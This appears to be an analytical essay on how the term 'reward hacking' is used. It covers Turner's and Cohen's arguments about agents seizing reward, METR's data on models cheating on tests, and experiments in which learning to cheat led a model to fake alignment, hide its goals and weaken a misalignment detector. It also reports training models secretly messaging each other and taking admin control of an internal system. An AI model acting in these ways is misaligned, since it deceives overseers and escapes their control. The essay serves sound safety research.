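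Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, concerns only reward optimisation. In one of its examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, and those are mostly about rubbish. Later the robot works out that the button causes these changes. If the robot pressed the button, it would become more inclined to press it again, but training has given it no reason to want that. This argument doesn't imply that the robot will be honest about the rubbish. It might still tip the bin over and collect the same rubbish twice.

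Turner nearly accepted the supposed refutation himself. He drafted a post conceding that some of the essay's predictions had failed, then remembered that the essay had not been about specification gaming. He blames the word "reward", and thinks few people would have seen a conflict if the reports had said that models were gaming specifications.

Turner is defending his own work here, but the essay's text supports him. It predicts that agents won't "intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal", which is compatible with a lot of cheating. He also recalls that the researcher John Wentworth once criticised him for not explaining why an AI trained to care about diamonds wouldn't game its specification. Turner often cites his 2022 essay but didn't cite it in his reply to Wentworth.

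The inference needs evidence, other than counts of cheating, that a model seeks reward. The study of o3's grader gap provides some, but aiming for what a grader rewards differs from trying to seize the reward. A model whose goal is to make its tests pass may rewrite them without having any goal about the stored reward value.

A system could also seize the source of its reward without wanting reward. Turner quotes his colleague Quintin Pope as saying that an AI might take control of the reward button to stop training from changing its values. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. An argument based on that motive wouldn't need the second step, but hard-coded tests wouldn't be evidence for it.

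### Reward maximisers "by definition"

Turner wrote the 2022 essay against a different inference. He says that prominent thinkers were predicting disaster from reinforcement learning and seemed to assume that it produces reward optimisers by definition. Their reasoning, as he describes it, can be set out as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise reward.
2. The trained agent's goal is therefore to maximise reward.
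3. A capable agent with that goal will take control of its reward.
4. Therefore, reinforcement learning is unsafe.

The meaning of "maximise" changes between the two steps of the argument. In the first step it describes the learning algorithm, which moves the policy towards higher scores, and in the second it describes what the policy itself is aiming for. Turner quotes Sutton and Barto's textbook, which defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", a definition that is accurate only in the first sense.

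One argument from selection is that if training favours agents that collect more reward, the agents that survive might be the ones that want it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that reliably accompanies reward. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

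Turner argues that convergence theorems don't close the gap either, because their conditions don't hold in practice. These theorems guarantee that some algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how much reward each situation can lead to, and passes high values back step by step to earlier situations. If a drug on the other side of the world offered an enormous reward, an agent following the finished table would cross the world to take it. But one condition for such guarantees is that the AI tries every action at least once, and an AI that did so would quickly destroy itself.

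Turner names two people who he thinks made the argument from definition. One is Yudkowsky, for his "List of Lethalities" (MIRI's *AGI Ruin*), but the list fits that description poorly. Item 16 says that training hard on an exact loss function (the quantity training tries to minimise) "doesn't thereby create an explicit internal representation of the loss function" that the AI then pursues. Yudkowsky's example is that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people don't explicitly pursue that. Turner's essay uses evolution to make a similar point against the argument from selection. Turner knew Yudkowsky's passage, because he quotes part of it in another essay to disagree with it.

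Reward does appear in the next few items, which may be what Turner had in mind. Yudkowsky writes that even if a system cared about exactly its reward signal, a powerful one could get that signal by deceiving or replacing the people who send it. He adds that known methods can at best aim a system at its inputs and rewards, and that a powerful enough system aimed at them would kill everyone to keep control of its reward button. These claims describe what would happen if training produced a reward maximiser, without assuming that it will.

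The other is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose co-authored paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) comes closer to the inference. It compares an AI that earns reward for satisfying requests to a bear that does tricks for fish and then realises it can just take the fish. It argues that such an AI would hide its intentions until it could take over safely, so the mere possibility of tampering "would logically create a strong self-preservation goal". The argument shows which behaviour would earn the most reward, but applying it to a trained system requires the further premise that the system is looking for that behaviour. Still, this is an argument about optimal behaviour rather than a definition, and Turner may have meant another text.

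Older theory does use the wording Turner objects to. Everitt and Hutter described a reinforcement-learning agent's goal as optimising a reward signal. This was a legitimate assumption for the ideal agents they studied, and Turner agrees that AIXI would seize its reward. The mistake is to apply the assumption to a neural network that got its behaviour from training. A note added to his essay in 2023 also limits its scope to methods like REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly instead of planning with a model of the environment.

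### The same conclusion from stated assumptions

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would intervene in its own reward if certain assumptions hold. Their argument doesn't rely on a definition.

The main example in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a program passes it to the agent as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: its reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with another number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent drops the first hypothesis.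 Its best plan is now to make the camera see a 1 forever. According to the article, the agent would keep finding uses for more energy to protect the camera, since asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all damage it.

Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this problem because it suggests that designers could avoid it by specifying the reward more carefully, even though the number on the box is already correct.

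In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen set out six assumptions. The table lists each assumption, a case where he thinks it could fail, and how well the assumption seems to fit current language models.

| Assumption | Where it could fail | Fit with language models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent guesses where reward comes from at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that don't require such guesses | Partial; some models reason about their graders |
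| It plans rationally and sees the value of testing its guesses | Agents designed not to, including one of Cohen's | Partial; coding agents run tests, but over short periods |
| It doesn't start with an overwhelming preference for the hypothesis its designers intended | Chess, where "winning earns reward" is much simpler than a theory about computers on Earth | Plausible; models already know about computers and graders |
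| Experiments are cheap compared with the reward at stake | Agents that care only about the next few rewards | Doubtful when training episodes are short |
| Some course of action would give it lasting control | An agent sealed in a room with its operator | Depends on the agent's access |
| It can defeat people who try to stop it | Agents not much more capable than people | No evidence so far |

The third assumption probably fits language models better than it fits most earlier systems. Cohen argues that once an agent has to understand cameras and computers for its work, it takes little more to consider that its reward comes from one of them.

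A larger problem is that the agent in the example can see its reward. A language model in ordinary training usually can't, because the number goes to the update rule, not into the model's input. Cohen replies that he uses "reward" for any observation that an agent treats as evidence about its goal. For a chatbot, this might be a user saying "perfect, that's great". In that sense, language models do have something to seize, such as a user's praise or the test results on a screen. But neither is the number that trains them, so anyone applying even this careful argument to a chatbot first needs to explain what "reward" means.

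It also matters whether the model is still learning. *Two notions of a goal* points out that after deployment, an agent with a training cut-off only chooses actions, whereas feedback keeps shaping a continual learner as it acts. Cohen's argument would apply more naturally to models that keep learning their goals after deployment.

Cohen expects an advanced agent to do nothing visibly wrong until it can resist being shut down, because acting sooner would lose it all its later reward. His argument therefore doesn't predict the crude cheating that researchers have found so far, and neither cheating on coding tests nor the rarity of tampering shows whether he is right. The expected delay also makes the argument hard to test on systems that are still safe to study.

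When the interviewers raised Turner's objection, Cohen asked whether a system could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to. He also thinks the comparison with evolution is weak, because evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them, but a training algorithm with a model of the world could have simulated one in advance.

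Cohen's disagreement with Turner is partly about wording. Cohen would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, and he regards this as equivalent to saying that it just wants to win. They still disagree about whether very capable systems would have to consider more than one explanation of where their reward comes from. If such systems would, and the other assumptions hold, then the argument that reinforcement learning leads systems to seize control works for them. Current language models don't clearly meet these conditions.

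### From a cheating model to a faulty reward

A third inference looks back at how a model was trained:

1. A model in use, or in a test, reward-hacks.
2. Reward hacking means exploiting a faulty reward.
3. Therefore, the model's training reward was faulty.

The first step uses "reward-hacks" to mean cheating on the task at hand, while the second uses it to describe a relationship between a model's behaviour and the reward it was trained on. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) separates the two meanings in a footnote: "the model doesn't receive any reward corresponding to its scores on our evaluations". METR also infers that models picked up the habit in training, but it does so more carefully, because it states its assumption that its tests resemble the training environments.

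METR's figures show that the amount of cheating may depend only loosely on faults in training. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, another set, and on one RE-Bench task it eventually cheated in every run. The model had the same training in both cases. METR suggests that it may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

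METR also relied on the hypothesis about training when deciding what to count as reward hacking. In many runs of a programming task, the agent wrote code to read the answers as if it had access to them. There were no answers to read, so METR wasn't sure this was cheating, but it counted the runs partly because reward hacking in training might have instilled the behaviour. That choice is reasonable for a survey of worrying behaviour, but it means those runs aren't independent evidence about training.

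Readers can easily draw the inference from the 2025 chess study, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, although the study doesn't state it. The study introduces specification gaming with examples of systems that exploited their training objectives, then shows language models cheating at a game described in a prompt. It doesn't examine the models' training. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, which adapted the chess test, uses the more cautious phrase "reward hacking-like behavior".

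Other experiments have produced cheating without a faulty reward. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large sets of fictional documents. One set describes Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other says it never does this. The documents discuss the behaviour but don't demonstrate it. The researchers trained several models to predict this text, then gave them tasks with opportunities to cut corners. The table shows how often two of the models did so.

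| Model | Before the documents | After reading that Claude reward-hacks | After reading that it never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |

Nobody had yet trained the models with reinforcement learning, so there was no reward that could be faulty. One model didn't cheat more after reading that Claude cheats, so the effect was not universal. Some criteria were also vague, such as whether a description used pretentious language.

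In a later test, Hu and colleagues first trained Haiku models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. The model trained on documents about a cheating Claude then tried to overwrite its tests in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on no such documents. Further, more realistic training reduced these attempts to about zero and weakened the other effects. The researchers call the work preliminary, and they used far more text on the subject than a model would normally see. The results show that such documents can cause cheating, but not that they explain much of the cheating in commercial models.

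Researchers have also made models more likely to game tasks by training them on data where every outcome was labelled correctly. A label on the final answer doesn't cover the reasoning behind it, so training could reinforce a preoccupation with passing the test even when every rewarded answer is honest.

The inference is more defensible as a claim about probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all training runs have a faulty reward, that 80% of the models from those runs cheat, and that 40% of the others do. Seeing a model cheat then raises the probability of a faulty reward from 50% to 67%. Training records can raise it much further. Rogero also cites a 2026 benchmark that links reinforcement learning after pretraining to higher rates of cheating. This supports METR's suspicion, though reinforcement learning with a sound reward might have the same effect if it taught models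 to persist no matter what.

### From rare tampering to a minor problem

The fourth inference is reassuring:

1. Language models rarely tamper with their rewards.
2. Tampering is what makes reward hacking dangerous.
3. Therefore, reward hacking by language models is a minor matter.

The argument's first step uses the narrow sense of tampering, while its conclusion covers every kind of cheating. Researchers have made statements that resemble parts of this argument. Turner cites the Anthropic study in which a model almost never modified its reward function, but only to argue that models don't optimise reward. METR calls the cheating it has observed "relatively benign (if annoying)" because the cheating is easy to spot, but goes on to warn of more serious risks.

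Anthropic published evidence against the second step in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers took a pretrained model, gave it hints about how to game its rewards and trained it on real coding work. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. Without being trained to, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned. When asked about its goals, it reasoned that it should hide its aim of hacking Anthropic's servers, and made up a harmless answer. When asked to help with the code for the safety study, it wrote a weaker tool for detecting misalignment.

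Rogero describes the increase in misaligned behaviour as drastic. After training with human feedback, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation but remained misaligned in programming work, so a developer who tested it mainly by chatting could have missed the problem.

Another remedy, "inoculation prompting", worked better. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. Prompts that permitted cheating greatly reduced the other misconduct, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. The proposed explanation is that when a model has permission to cheat, it doesn't learn to associate cheating with deception or sabotage. The difference in results supports this, since it suggests that the effect of rewarding a cheat depends on what the model has been told about cheating.

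The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses the method as a backstop when training Claude. The method is not a complete solution. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why it works, and cites a 2026 paper by Jan Dubiński and colleagues on how common interventions can hide misalignment until a particular context triggers it.

The experiment shows what learning to cheat can do to a model, but not how often models learn to cheat in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the hints. It still refutes the reassuring inference. A cheat earns reward, the update strengthens whatever produced the cheat, and the changed model behaves badly elsewhere. This does not require the model to want reward, know where it is stored or interfere with its delivery, so even a perfectly secure reward channel would not prevent it.

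METR describes another route to serious harm that doesn't involve seizing reward. Models that share their developers' aims are unlikely to cheat, while misaligned ones may cheat to collect reward or to stop training from changing their goals. An exploitable reward could therefore favour misaligned models. Punishing the cheating that a monitor catches may only teach models to cheat more subtly, so METR suggests using the monitor to find and fix faults in the scoring code.

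A case at OpenAI shows that models can cause trouble without altering a reward, although it was not a controlled test of how cheating spreads. According to Rogero, models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later had administrator control of it. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

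Models seldom rewrote their reward functions in the tested settings, but this doesn't show how much harm other kinds of cheating can do.

### Whether definitions prevented the harm

Loose terms may do little harm when authors say what they mean. One reader of Turner's later essay said he often talks about AI "wanting reward" when he means that it does things that would score highly on an untampered reward function. He thought this was obvious from context but allowed that it might not be. METR and Hu and colleagues both define "reward hacking" broadly, and neither relies on a hidden change of meaning. Cohen uses "reward" in an unusual way but explains it when asked. Yudkowsky's argument would still hold with a different word throughout.

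This reply is largely right about the authors. Few of the people named in connection with these four inferences clearly make the error in their own work, and Turner's charge against Yudkowsky is weak. There is much better evidence that readers were confused, including the people who asked Turner the question.

Definitions can also get lost when others repeat a result. METR's clarification is in a footnote to a post with "Reward Hacking" in its title. Rogero reproduces METR's cheating rates without the footnote, after introducing reward hacking as something models learn because training reinforces high scores. He doesn't draw the faulty inference, and says elsewhere that reward hacking can occur without reinforcement learning. But a reader who saw only his table could easily assume that the models had earned reward for those scores.
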